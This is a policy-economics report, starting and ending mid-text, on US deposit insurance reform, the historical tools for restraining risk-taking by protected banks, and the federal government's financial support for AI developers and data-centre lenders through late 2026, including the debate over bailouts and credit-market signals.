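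The bill would also lower the ratio of the insurance fund to the deposits it insures. If the new limit added $1 trillion of insured deposits, the ratio would fall from its late-2025 level of 1.40 percent to about 1.28 percent, below the legal minimum of 1.35 percent. The bill avoids this on paper by counting the new deposits gradually over ten years, although the fund would insure all of them from the start. Representative Andy Barr objected to this feature in the $10 million version, according to American Banker's *Deposit insurance reform momentum slows in House*. The cost is uncertain because banks do not report separately how much of these accounts is uninsured. The FDIC told Congress that it would need new figures from banks, as American Banker's *House gives deposit insurance reform another try* reports.

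Large banks oppose the bill because they would pay higher premiums without getting the higher limit. Some small bankers dislike it too. In *Even amended, the Hagerty-Alsobrooks bill remains the wrong answer*, Kennedy and Wilcox warn that it would help credit unions take business customers from banks. Kennedy and Wilcox would rather revive a programme from the 2008 crisis that fully insured such accounts, and use it only when needed. Barr has introduced a bill to do something similar. Emergency cover of this kind avoids insuring large accounts in calm years, but if businesses come to expect it in every crisis, it becomes another implicit guarantee.

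None of these proposals had become law by the autumn of 2026. In July the House passed a broader banking bill by 270 votes to 155, according to ICBA. Representative Maxine Waters had submitted an amendment to expand coverage for business accounts, but the House debated the bill under a rule that allowed no amendments (House Rules Committee, *H.R. 6955*, 2026). The bill then needed 60 votes in the Senate (Williams, *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate*, 2026).

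Congress did change the rules for reciprocal deposits that summer, according to *Congress has leveled the deposit playing field for community banks* (Ludwig, 2026). In a reciprocal arrangement, banks exchange parts of their customers' large deposits so that each part is below the $250,000 limit. A business can then insure several million dollars while dealing with one bank, so the official limit matters less for customers who use these arrangements.

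A group of community banks also plans to sell private insurance for deposits above the federal limit, according to Wack (2026), in *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?* Sceptics point to the uneven record of such schemes. This one would have no government backing, as was the case with the Ohio and Maryland funds that collapsed in 1985.

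## What has restrained risk-taking by protected banks

Creditors who expect someone else to cover their losses have little reason to watch a bank, so something else has to restrain its owners. American lawmakers and bankers have tried making shareholders liable for more than their investment when a bank fails, and making banks cover one another's debts. Since the 1930s they have relied more on deposit insurance premiums, capital rules and examiners.

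### Shareholders who could lose twice their investment

From the early nineteenth century until the 1930s, shareholders in most American banks had double liability. If a bank failed, someone who held a share with a face value of $100 lost the share and could owe the receiver up to $100 more. Senator John Sherman, who helped design the national banks, said the rule would "prevent the stockholders and directors of a bank from engaging in hazardous operations".

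The earlier gamble has a 25 percent chance of adding 30 to a bank's assets and a 75 percent chance of reducing them by 20. Suppose the bank owes depositors 100 and its shares have a total face value of 5.

| Bank | Liability | Owners' expected wealth without the gamble | Owners' expected wealth with the gamble | Gain from gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent, assets of 105 | Limited | 5 | 8.75 | 3.75 |
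| Solvent, assets of 105 | Double | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Insolvent, assets of 90 | Limited | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Insolvent, assets of 90 | Double | −5 | 1.25 | 6.25 |

Double liability removes the whole gain from this gamble while the bank is solvent. Once the bank is insolvent, double liability encourages the owners to gamble, because they will owe the extra 5 if the regulator closes the bank today and can avoid paying it only if a bet succeeds.

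*Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) found that banks in states with double liability took less risk, but that the rule did not guarantee stability when distress was widespread. In Grossman's figures for 1892 to 1930, states with double liability had fewer bank failures than states with ordinary limited liability in normal years, but more in crises. *Liability Insurance, Extended Liability, Branching, and Financial Stability* (Goodspeed, 2017) cites a 2013 finding by Kris Mitchener and Gary Richardson that banks with extended liability borrowed less relative to their capital and kept more of their profits as a cushion.

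But states chose their own liability laws, and cautious states may have had cautious bankers anyway. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, avoided this problem by comparing bankers within New England between 1867 and 1880. New marital property laws protected a wife's wealth from her husband's creditors, so a banker who married after the law changed had less to lose than one who married before. Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest where the law had reduced a banker's liability most, which makes it hard to attribute them to some other difference between the two groups.

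*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) tests the effect of double liability during the Great Depression. It compares about 4,200 state banks of similar size in neighbouring states within the same Federal Reserve district, and uses national banks, which all had double liability, to check for local differences. Banks with limited liability were 29 percent more likely to get into serious trouble than those with double liability. They were 20 percent more likely to close permanently and 69 percent more likely to be taken over. The overall result depends partly on counting every takeover as a sign of distress, which will not always be right. In 1928 the limited-liability banks had borrowed no more and held no less cash than the others, so an examiner reading their balance sheets would not have picked them out as riskier.

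Double liability also reassures depositors, who may then watch the bank less closely. Liberty Street Economics (2018), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes a model in which this effect can cancel or outweigh the owners' greater caution. Some researchers have found that depositors withdrew more from limited-liability banks in crises, and infer that those depositors were more watchful. Aldunate and colleagues argue instead that those banks were in worse condition. Weaker monitoring by depositors is less of a concern at banks where they are already insured.

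Double liability lost political support in the Depression. Receivers demanded money from shareholders who had already lost their savings, many of whom had never helped run the bank. Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller found in 1992 that receivers of national banks had collected only about half of what they demanded. Federal deposit insurance seemed to make double liability unnecessary, and Congress ended double liability for national banks in 1933 and 1935. Thirty-one states had followed by 1944.

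### Banks that guaranteed one another

Before the Civil War, Indiana, Ohio and Iowa extended liability for a bank's debts to its competitors. Each state had a "State Bank" that did no business of its own. Its "branches" were independent banks with their own shareholders and profits, and when one failed, the others had to pay its creditors. Indiana's branches guaranteed all of each other's debts, while those in Ohio and Iowa guaranteed only banknotes. Ohio and Iowa also had funds that reimbursed the banks that paid, according to the FDIC (2024).

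The branches could protect themselves through a state board that included one director from each branch and members chosen by the legislature. The board examined every branch two or three times a year and could limit its loans, restrict its dividends or close it (Clement 2010, *An Antebellum Lesson*). New York's Safety Fund, by contrast, had three commissioners for about 90 banks. The commissioners could not own bank shares and could close a bank only if it was insolvent or had broken the law.

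| | Indiana | Ohio | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1834–1857 | 1845–1863 | 1829–1863 |
| Members | 13 | 34 | about 90 at first |
| What members owed if one failed | All its debts | Its notes | Limited yearly payments to a fund |
| Result | No failures | Four failures; noteholders paid in full | Fund ran out in 1841–1842; some creditors waited years |

Calomiris (1990), in *Is Deposit Insurance Necessary?*, concluded that insurance systems worked when banks regulated themselves and mutual liability made that regulation credible. Compulsory state systems, including those of the 1920s, failed. Weber (2011), in *Bank Liability Insurance Schemes Before 1865*, reached a similar view. On this view, member banks need both a reason to restrain one another's risk-taking and the power to do it.

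That reason weakens as the number of members grows. Suppose a branch fails with a shortfall of 12 and the others share it equally. In Indiana each of the 12 survivors pays 1, which is 20 percent of the capital of the small bank described earlier. In Ohio each of the 33 survivors pays 0.36, or about 7 percent. A 1989 article by Calomiris described the successful systems as broad enough to cover nearly all banks but narrow enough for members to monitor each other.

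Three cases are too few to prove that a small membership was essential. Ohio's system had more than twice as many members as Indiana's and still honoured every note. Indiana's branches also had a near-monopoly on banking in the state until the free banking law of 1852, so they had valuable charters to protect, which alone could have made them cautious.

Mutual liability did not stop runs either. Indiana's branches suspended payments in May 1837, like most American banks. Outside Indiana, banks in these insurance systems failed about as often as comparable uninsured banks, or somewhat more often. Hartley, an economist at Mount Holyoke College, disputes that mutual liability succeeded at all.

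Goodspeed offers the most direct evidence against mutual insurance, but it is weak evidence about how the insured branches behaved. He compared neighbouring counties on either side of state borders from 1794 to 1863, and found that banks in counties with a long history of mutual insurance were more likely to fail. A long history of double liability had the opposite effect, in crises as well as in normal years. But only Indiana had mutual insurance of all debts, and no insured branch there failed. The extra failures linked to such insurance must therefore have been at other banks in the same counties, probably the free banks that opened in the 1850s.

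These systems ended because their members left. Free banking laws gave founders another way to start a bank, and the federal tax on state banknotes then drove most of the remaining members to take national charters.

### The New York Clearing House

Bankers in Manhattan built a similar arrangement without a law. In 1853, 52 banks founded the New York Clearing House to settle cheques among themselves, and from 1857 it also lent to members during panics. A member short of cash received loan certificates, which other members accepted in place of cash when settling cheques. The borrower could then use its cash to pay depositors. If a borrower failed, the other members shared the loss in proportion to their capital, so they had reason to insist that every member be sound.

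Yue, Luo and Ingram (2013), in *The Failure of Private Regulation*, followed 240 Manhattan banks and trust companies until 1913, just before the Federal Reserve took over the Clearing House's work. About 90 percent belonged to the Clearing House at its founding, but fewer than 40 percent did by 1907. The large banks that controlled it had raised the minimum capital for members tenfold. They also kept out trust companies, which competed for deposits and did not have to hold the cash reserves the law required of banks. In 1903 the Clearing House told trust companies that settled cheques through a member to hold cash reserves of 15 percent, and most of them stopped using it rather than comply.

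In October 1907 a failed attempt to corner a copper company's shares started runs on the institutions that had financed the attempt. The New York Clearing House immediately helped three affected members. On 22 October it refused a loan to Knickerbocker Trust, the city's third-largest trust company, because it lent only to members. Knickerbocker failed, and the panic grew much worse. Ten banks and trust companies in the New York area failed in four days.

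Yue and colleagues estimated how members' safety changed as more institutions stayed outside. Their coefficients imply the following odds of failure for a member, compared with an otherwise similar non-member:

| Share of institutions outside the Clearing House | Member's odds of failing, relative to a non-member |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 38% (the average) | 0.28 |
| 58% | 1.0 |

By 1907 more than 60 percent were outside the Clearing House, so on these estimates membership no longer offered any protection. The exact turning point depends on assuming that the effect grew steadily. Exclusion also increased in the same decades as trust companies and speculation grew, and the study counts absorption by another bank as failure. But the events of 1907 support the study's main conclusion. The Clearing House could restrain only its members, and its leaders gained from keeping competitors out until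 those competitors' failures threatened their own banks.

### Premiums that rise with risk

An insurer can discourage risk by charging more for it. The FDIC charged banks a flat rate for almost sixty years, until the thrift crisis made that hard to defend. The Chicago Fed's *What We Know About the Deposit Insurance Problem* (1990) put the possible shortfall at insolvent banks and thrifts as high as $200 billion, or more than $2,000 per household. In 1991 Congress ordered the FDIC to link premiums to risk.

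The FDIC's first risk-based premium scale, in 1993, sorted banks into nine groups by their capital and supervisors' ratings. The safest paid 0.23 percent of deposits a year and the riskiest 0.31 percent. Then the insurance fund reached its target size, and Congress barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalised, highly rated banks as long as the fund stayed at that level. More than 90 percent of banks therefore paid nothing from 1996 to 2006, including many that were lending heavily on property. By the end of 2009, the fund was $20.9 billion in deficit.

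The FDIC adopted a steeper scale for 2023, running from 0.05 to 0.32 percent of a bank's assets minus its capital, before adjustments. For the small bank with deposits of 95, that is between 0.05 and 0.30 a year. In the option example, the bank's guarantee rose in value from 0.4 to 3.7 when its owners tripled the volatility of its assets. Even if the FDIC moved the bank from the lowest rate to the highest at once, the increase in its premium would recover less than a tenth of the owners' gain, although the example exaggerates the risk at most banks.

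Insurance premiums have continued to vary too little with risk, partly because banks lobby against larger differences and because a high charge can push a weak bank into failure. Congress also tied premiums to the size of the insurance fund, which is largest after years with few failures, so banks paid least when they were making the loans that later went bad. A better formula would still have to measure risk years ahead. Most failures can be predicted from a bank's accounts a year in advance, but by then the bank has already made the bad loans.

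### Capital rules and early closure

Capital requirements give owners more to lose, as double liability did, and the money is already in the bank when losses come. Double liability adds nothing to a bank's resources until the bank has failed, so any reduction in failures must come from changes in behaviour. Aldunate and colleagues point out that this makes their study useful for judging capital rules. Higher capital requirements should change behaviour in a similar way, as well as absorbing losses.

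Since about 1990, American regulators have measured banks' capital both against total assets and against assets weighted by risk. In the weighted measure, ordinary business loans count in full, most home loans count for half, and cash and federal government bonds count as zero. The small bank has capital of 5 and loans of 75. If all the loans are to businesses, its capital is 6.7 percent of weighted assets. If it replaces 50 of the 75 with home loans, the ratio rises to 10 percent, even though its capital has not changed and house prices may be about to fall.

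The 1991 law, the FDIC Improvement Act, used these ratios to limit regulators' discretion. It was meant to end the forbearance that had kept insolvent thrifts open. Under its system of "prompt corrective action", a bank falls to a lower category if it misses any one of several minimums. The two main ones were as follows:

| Category | Capital, share of total assets | Capital, share of weighted assets | Consequence |
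|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | 10% or more | No special limits |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% or more | 8% or more | Needs permission to take brokered deposits |
| Undercapitalised | Under 4% | Under 8% | Must file a recovery plan and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 3% | Under 6% | Regulator must impose stronger measures, such as a sale of new shares |
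| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | | Regulator must normally close it or take control within 90 days |

The law appeared to work at first. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in 2001 that banks had responded by raising their capital ratios, and had not taken offsetting risks. If regulators could always close a bank while it still had 2 percent capital, the insurance fund would lose almost nothing.

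The bank failures of 2008 to 2013 cost the deposit insurance fund about $73 billion, according to the FDIC's *Crisis and Response* (2017). The 489 failed banks had assets of $686 billion, so the fund lost $11 for every $100 of assets, about the same as in the failures of 1980 to 1994. Excluding Washington Mutual, a thrift that JPMorgan Chase bought at no cost to the fund, the loss was $19 for every $100. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office reported that every bank that went through the corrective process for low capital and then failed had cost the fund money. Relative to assets, those losses were about as large as losses at failed banks that had not gone through the process.

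The triggers came too late because they relied on reported capital. A bank that reports assets of 100 and deposits of 98 has only just fallen into the lowest capital category. If its assets are really worth 80, the deposit insurance fund has already lost 18. United Fidelity's accounts were just as misleading two months before it failed in 2026.

Regulators could also help a bank avoid the triggers. In May 2008 the Office of Thrift Supervision let IndyMac, a California thrift it regulated, count $18 million of new capital as if it had arrived in March. That kept IndyMac in the top capital category, where it could take brokered deposits without permission. IndyMac failed in July and cost the deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion.

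### Examiners inside banks

Examiners read loan files and question managers, which can reveal problems that reported capital doesn't show. They visit most American banks every 12 to 18 months and keep permanent teams at the largest. They rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (access to cash) and sensitivity to market prices. The ratings are secret, but they affect the bank's deposit insurance premiums and what its regulator lets it do.

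When the Bank Board moved a district office to Dallas in 1983, thrift examinations in that district fell, which created an accidental test of whether examination reduces risk. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found in 2021 that thrifts in the district had taken more risk after the move than similar thrifts elsewhere, and that more of them had failed.

How strict examiners are matters, as well as how often they visit. Many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how the two treat the same bank. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found in 2014 that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks reported worse loans and higher capital ratios under federal examiners. States whose examiners were more lenient than federal ones had higher bank failure rates.

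Correia, Luck and Verner found in *Supervising Failing Banks* that supervisors foresaw most failures. In the 2008 crisis, stricter supervisors also made weak banks pay smaller dividends, so owners took less money out.

The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, published in April 2023, found that examiners saw problems but acted slowly. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk, but they made no formal finding until November 2022. When the bank's own model showed too much of this risk, managers changed the model's assumptions so that the measured risk fell.

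The FDIC's review of Signature Bank, published the same day, blamed poor management but also found fault with the FDIC's own work. An average of 40 percent of the posts for supervising large banks in the FDIC's New York office had been vacant or filled by temporary staff since 2020. The review concluded that the FDIC could have escalated its criticisms sooner.

In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to limit formal criticism mostly to practices that could cause a bank material financial harm. This could shift examiners' attention from paperwork to dangers like Silicon Valley Bank's bonds. But examiners have usually erred by acting too late, and the change could also make them wait for firmer proof.

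### What a supervisor needs to know

Insurance premiums and risk weights require the most information, because they depend on estimates of future losses. Early closure requires only the current value of a bank's assets, but most loans have no market price, and the bank's own staff know the most about them. Examiners can learn some of what the staff know, though they depend heavily on the bank's records and models. A simple minimum ratio of capital to total assets requires no estimate of which assets are risky, but it still relies on the bank's own accounts and gives owners a reason to choose the riskiest assets the rule allows.

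Double liability doesn't require anyone to measure risk in advance, because shareholders pay only after a failure has revealed the loss. But a receiver has to find the shareholders, and they must have the money. Mutual liability leaves the monitoring to other bankers, who may judge a loan better than an official can. But these bankers also compete with the bank they monitor, so an official still has to make sure they don't use their power to shut out rivals, as the Clearing House did.

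Supervisors have information about some kinds of losses. For example, anyone can use a government bond's market price to calculate how much value it has lost. Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses were public, but its main capital ratio was still about 12 percent at the end of 2022 because the rules let the bank exclude those losses.

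## Government support for AI developers by late 2026

Bank depositors have a written federal guarantee, and in return banks pay premiums and submit to examinations. In early December 2026, lenders to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had no such guarantee. The federal government helped the industry in other ways, and people who argued over an "AI bailout" often meant different kinds of help.

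### Six kinds of support

| Kind of support | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Purchases and contracts | Exist: agencies buy AI services, and officials help sell American AI abroad |
| Tax credits | Exist for data centres; OpenAI has asked for more |
| Loans and loan guarantees | Exist for a power plant; OpenAI has asked for wider use |
| Equity stakes | Exist in Intel and other firms; discussed for Nvidia and leading developers |
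| Rescue of a failing developer | Nobody has promised one, and officials have denied planning one |
| Public relief after an AI accident | No special scheme; Congress would probably decide afterwards |

AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists much of the existing support. The $1 billion loan in the third row is to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and power Microsoft's data centres. Equity stakes are the form of support that has spread furthest beyond AI. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* describes holdings ranging from small mining firms to the chipmaker Intel.

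These kinds of support cost the government money at different times. A tax credit costs the same whether the company later prospers or fails, while a loan guarantee may cost nothing for years and then a great deal if the borrower defaults. Shareholders are paid only after lenders, so a government that owns 5 percent of a company has not promised the company's lenders anything.

The last row has attracted little attention in the bailout debate, which is mostly about companies that run out of money. An accident could also leave victims with claims that a developer cannot pay. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress limited the airlines' liability and set up a public fund for victims, although no earlier law had provided for either.

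### The "backstop" remark

In March 2025, months before federal help for AI developers became controversial, OpenAI wrote to the White House in favour of tax credits, loans and other support for companies building AI infrastructure. In October it asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to the wider AI supply chain, including data centres.

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow companies to finance data-centre chips. Many people took this as a request for a bailout. Friar soon withdrew the word "backstop", saying it had "muddied the point".

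The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, also ruled out a bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major companies building the most advanced models, and added, "If one fails, others will take its place" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*). On 7 November unnamed officials said that a financial backstop was not being considered, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

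Altman had therefore rejected the guarantee that Friar described, but he made one exception. He wrote that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees as part of supporting the construction of chip factories in the United States. Such guarantees differ from a rescue, but a government that refuses to rescue any company can still end up paying the lenders whose loans it has guaranteed.

On 18 November, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to ask whether they had prepared any "explicit or implicit backstop" (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She said that OpenAI had also asked for grants or loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president support industries needed for national defence. Warren objected that taxpayers could carry the risk while executives and investors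 kept the profits, but she did not oppose tax credits and loan guarantees in themselves.

She also suspected that OpenAI was deliberately tying itself to the rest of the economy so that the government would have to save it. The letter contains no direct evidence of such a plan, and a company that only wanted a lot of computing power quickly might have signed the same contracts.

On 29 January 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, about the company's commitments to spend nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years, or about $175 billion a year, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026). OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar of revenue, so its revenue in those six months was less than $4.5 billion. OpenAI would have to grow enormously, or keep raising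 money from investors, to meet the commitments. The White House had not answered Warren's first letter.

### Talk of federal stakes

In June 2026 the discussion moved from loans to ownership. On 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, had made a similar case days earlier (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Under one proposal OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic stayed out, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

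In July, the *Financial Times* reported that Altman was floating the idea that each leading AI company should give 5 percent of its shares to a national investment fund, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raised the problem that the government would then own part of the companies it regulates. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

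In an interview that *TIME* published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading developers, but when the interviewers asked why the government did not take shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that he cited the government's 10 percent stake in Intel, which he said had made about $60 billion.

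A donated stake would move money from the companies to the public, the opposite of a bailout, but it might still lead lenders to expect a rescue. If the government held shares in a company and officials had praised it as a national partner, its bankruptcy would embarrass them more. Investors in Fannie Mae relied on similar ties even though officials repeatedly denied that the government backed the company. That is a reason to watch for such expectations among lenders to AI companies, but it does not show that they exist.

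### Promises not to rescue

By autumn 2026, falling prices for AI companies' debt had made the companies' possible failure a practical concern. On 29 October, thirteen House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution against any rescue. The Congressional Progressive Caucus's *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026) says the aim is to let failed companies go bankrupt and spend public money on workers and retirees instead.

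The text, by Casar (2026), names the tools that officials might use:

- emergency lending by the Federal Reserve under section 13(3) of its governing law;
- the Exchange Stabilization Fund, a Treasury fund that guaranteed money market funds in 2008;
- direct purchases of shares in a failing company;
- guarantees of its debt.

The Federal Reserve's power to make emergency loans under section 13(3) is narrower than it was in 2008. Since 2010 the law has barred the Fed from using that power to rescue a single company or to lend to an insolvent one. The Fed could still lend to a broad class of companies, as it did in 2020, so it could more easily help the whole AI industry in a panic than save OpenAI alone.

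*‘Let Them Fail’* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress within days and that Waters was expected to lead the House committee that oversees banking. But a resolution of this kind states an opinion and would not bind the Treasury, the Federal Reserve or a later Congress. It lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

Senator Adam Schiff of California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, published an article in the *Wall Street Journal* on 19 November, "No AI Company Is Too Big to Fail". Introducing it online, Schiff (2026) wrote that AI posed a "systemic risk to the economy" and that Congress must rule out a taxpayer-funded bailout. The next day the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, made a similar demand in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), saying that financial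 markets seemed to be buckling. Schiff then planned his own resolution, the first in the Senate, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026). In a video on 1 December, *AI Isn’t Too Big to Fail*, Schiff (2026) put the past year's investment in AI at $1 trillion.

The administration was considering putting more public money into the industry, while Democrats were promising to keep it out. On 24 November Trump told the *New York Post* that he had thought about a federal stake in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, and that it was "probably not too late". A week later White House officials said people should take the idea seriously (Faisal, 2026, *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports*). Trump had not yet proposed it to Nvidia, and nobody had disclosed a size, price or date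 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal*). Nvidia was not short of money, so buying its shares would not be a rescue in the ordinary sense.

### Who lends for data centres

Companies other than the developers owe much of the debt behind AI. Such a company often builds a single data centre, sells bonds to pay for it, and repays them from one tenant's rent. According to 董's report on a Chinese financial news site, *Coreweave是否会引爆美国垃圾债市场？*, Morgan Stanley counted at least 20 such bonds in the high-risk debt market, worth $45.6 billion in total.

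The largest tenant was CoreWeave, which rents out computing power to AI developers. Its rent supported seven of the bonds, worth $14.1 billion. A developer pays CoreWeave for computing, CoreWeave pays rent to the owner of the building, and the owner pays the bondholders. If the developer stops paying, CoreWeave, the owner and the bondholders may all receive less than they are owed.

The newest bonds covered 85 to 95 percent of a project's cost. Suppose a data centre costs 100, with 90 lent by bondholders and 10 put in by the owners. If the tenant fails, the building and its equipment are worth whatever another tenant will pay to use them.

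| Value of the data centre after the tenant fails | Owners lose | Bondholders lose |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 0 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 10 | 30 |

A federal guarantee of the bonds would shift the losses in the last column to taxpayers. Without a guarantee, they fall on whoever holds the debt, which can include pension funds, insurers and private lending funds. The owners' stake of 10 is twice the capital of the small bank described earlier, but the data centre depends on a single tenant, while the bank has many borrowers.

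Some projects carry a second risk because they are unfinished. Galaxy Digital borrowed $3.51 billion for a site in Lubbock, Texas, that is due for completion in March 2028. Its bondholders depend on the builders finishing the site and on CoreWeave being able to pay rent from then on.

The total is uncertain. Casar's resolution says AI-related firms hold "trillions of dollars in debt", much of it from private lenders that disclose little. The figure must cover far more than the data-centre bonds Morgan Stanley counted, and it includes borrowing by large, profitable companies that could repay it with income from their other businesses.

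The government could also bear losses through an existing guarantee, deposit insurance. If a bank lends heavily to data centres and fails, the FDIC must repay its insured depositors. Casar's resolution would not change that, because it allows the normal legal process for closing insolvent financial firms.

Shareholders have even more at stake than lenders. According to the resolution, ten or fewer large AI-related companies are worth more than $27 trillion, equal to over 80 percent of the country's yearly output. A fall in their share prices would hurt many households, but the government did not rescue shareholders when internet stocks collapsed after 2000. Debt makes a rescue more likely because lenders that take losses can also fail.

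### What credit prices show

Lenders who fear a default can buy a credit default swap, which works like insurance on a company's debt. According to *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026), more investors were buying these swaps in mid-October 2026 to protect against defaults by CoreWeave and Oracle, a software company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2032, which it had sold only in June, had fallen below 80 cents on the dollar.

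Prices rose again in late November. At one point on 25 November, insuring $100 of CoreWeave's debt cost $15.34 a year, according to *AI债务风险骤升* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Oracle's price had reached a record $3.56 the day before. If lenders expected to lose 60 percent of their money in a default, CoreWeave's price implies that its chance of default was about 15.34 ÷ 60, or 26 percent a year, and more than 70 percent over five years. The true odds are probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for bearing the risk.

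These prices alone cannot show whether lenders expect a rescue. As with the spread on a bank's bonds, the price depends on the chance of insolvency multiplied by the chance of no rescue. The same price could therefore come from a fairly weak company that nobody expects the government to save, or from a weaker one that lenders think it might save. The table again assumes that lenders lose 60 percent without a rescue and nothing with one.

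| Assumed chance of a rescue | Yearly chance that CoreWeave becomes insolvent | Yearly chance that Oracle becomes insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 6% |
| 25% | 34% | 8% |
| 50% | 51% | 12% |

The $15 price of insuring CoreWeave's lenders shows that investors are not sure Washington would repay them. An investor who was sure would insure the lenders for far less.

Data-centre bonds point the same way. The table gives the average extra interest they paid on 28 September, before the October fall in prices.

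| Tenant | Extra interest over government debt |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about 1.5 points |
| Fluidstack, with Google backing the lease | about 1.95 points |
| CoreWeave | about 4 points |

The bonds were similar in structure and rating, so lenders evidently cared a great deal about who would pay the rent and whether a rich company backed it. They would have cared much less if they had expected the government to cover any shortfall. But construction risk explains some of the gap, since one nearly finished CoreWeave project paid only 2.18 points.

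Credit ratings reveal little about government support for AI developers. S&P said on 25 November that it might lower Nvidia's AA rating, but its reason was how the board had handled the departure and return of the chief executive, Jensen Huang. Separate ratings with and without expected government support would help, as they do for banks, but no agency appears to publish them for AI developers.

Two investors quoted that week talked about ordinary credit risk, and neither was quoted as expecting a government rescue. Nick Ferres of Vantage Point Asset Management said the market was pricing in the risk of circular financing, in which AI companies invest in their own customers, and of off-balance-sheet commitments. Robert Cohen of DoubleLine Capital thought the bonds were worth buying because their prices already reflected the risks.

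Nobody appears to have measured whether lenders to AI developers expect a rescue. A researcher could use the method that O'Hara and Shaw used for banks in 1984 to check whether the price of AI companies' debt rose relative to other debt after Friar's remark and fell after the denials. Separating the effect of such remarks from other news would be hard. The cost of insuring Nvidia's debt hit a record the day after Trump's comment about the company, but S&P issued its warning that same day. Most of the AI companies with traded credit default swaps are also suppliers or, like Google's parent Alphabet, developers with large profits from other businesses. Their swap prices are weak evidence of what lenders expect for a developer that depends on new investment to pay its bills.

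### Subsidy, bailout or replacement

AI Now argues that the bailout has already begun. It defines a bailout as government support that prevents the collapse of a company or industry, and counts federal investments, tax credits, purchases and export deals. Most of these do not clearly meet that definition, because they help companies expand and would exist even if none were in danger. The government's stake in Intel comes closest, since the government took it in August 2025, after Intel had lost nearly $19 billion in 2024. But Intel's troubles came from its chip business, and it is not a leading developer of AI models.

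AI Now's case is stronger if some companies could not have raised money without federal help. Subsidies would then be saving firms that would otherwise have failed, even though no official announced a rescue. Testing this would require an estimate of how much investors would have lent without the subsidies, and nobody has published a good one.

Sacks's argument that others would replace a failed developer is plausible if only one company fails. Albergotti makes the same case, describing technology companies as groups of talented people and saying it is useful when a failure disperses them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, almost all the company's employees threatened to move to Microsoft. If OpenAI failed, a rival that won its customers would need more computing power and might take over its data centres, paying enough rent to repay much of the debt.

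This works less well if several developers fail together because customers will not pay enough for AI. Nobody then needs the empty data centres, and bondholders' losses are largest when other lenders are also weak. Acharya and Yorulmazer argued that governments find it hardest to refuse to rescue banks when many fail together. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Albergotti quotes but disagrees with, adds a reason for rescue that never applied to banks. If officials believe that the country must beat China in AI, he writes, public money and bailouts "seem like the natural endpoint".

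## How government backing could change the risks AI developers take

An AI developer can lose its investors' money or injure people who never dealt with it, and either can happen without the other. A company can go bankrupt because too few customers pay for its models, while a profitable one can release a model that helps someone shut down a power grid. Banking history is a fairly good guide to how government backing would affect investors' losses, but a weaker guide to public harm, which backing could make more or less likely.

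### Building what private lenders would refuse

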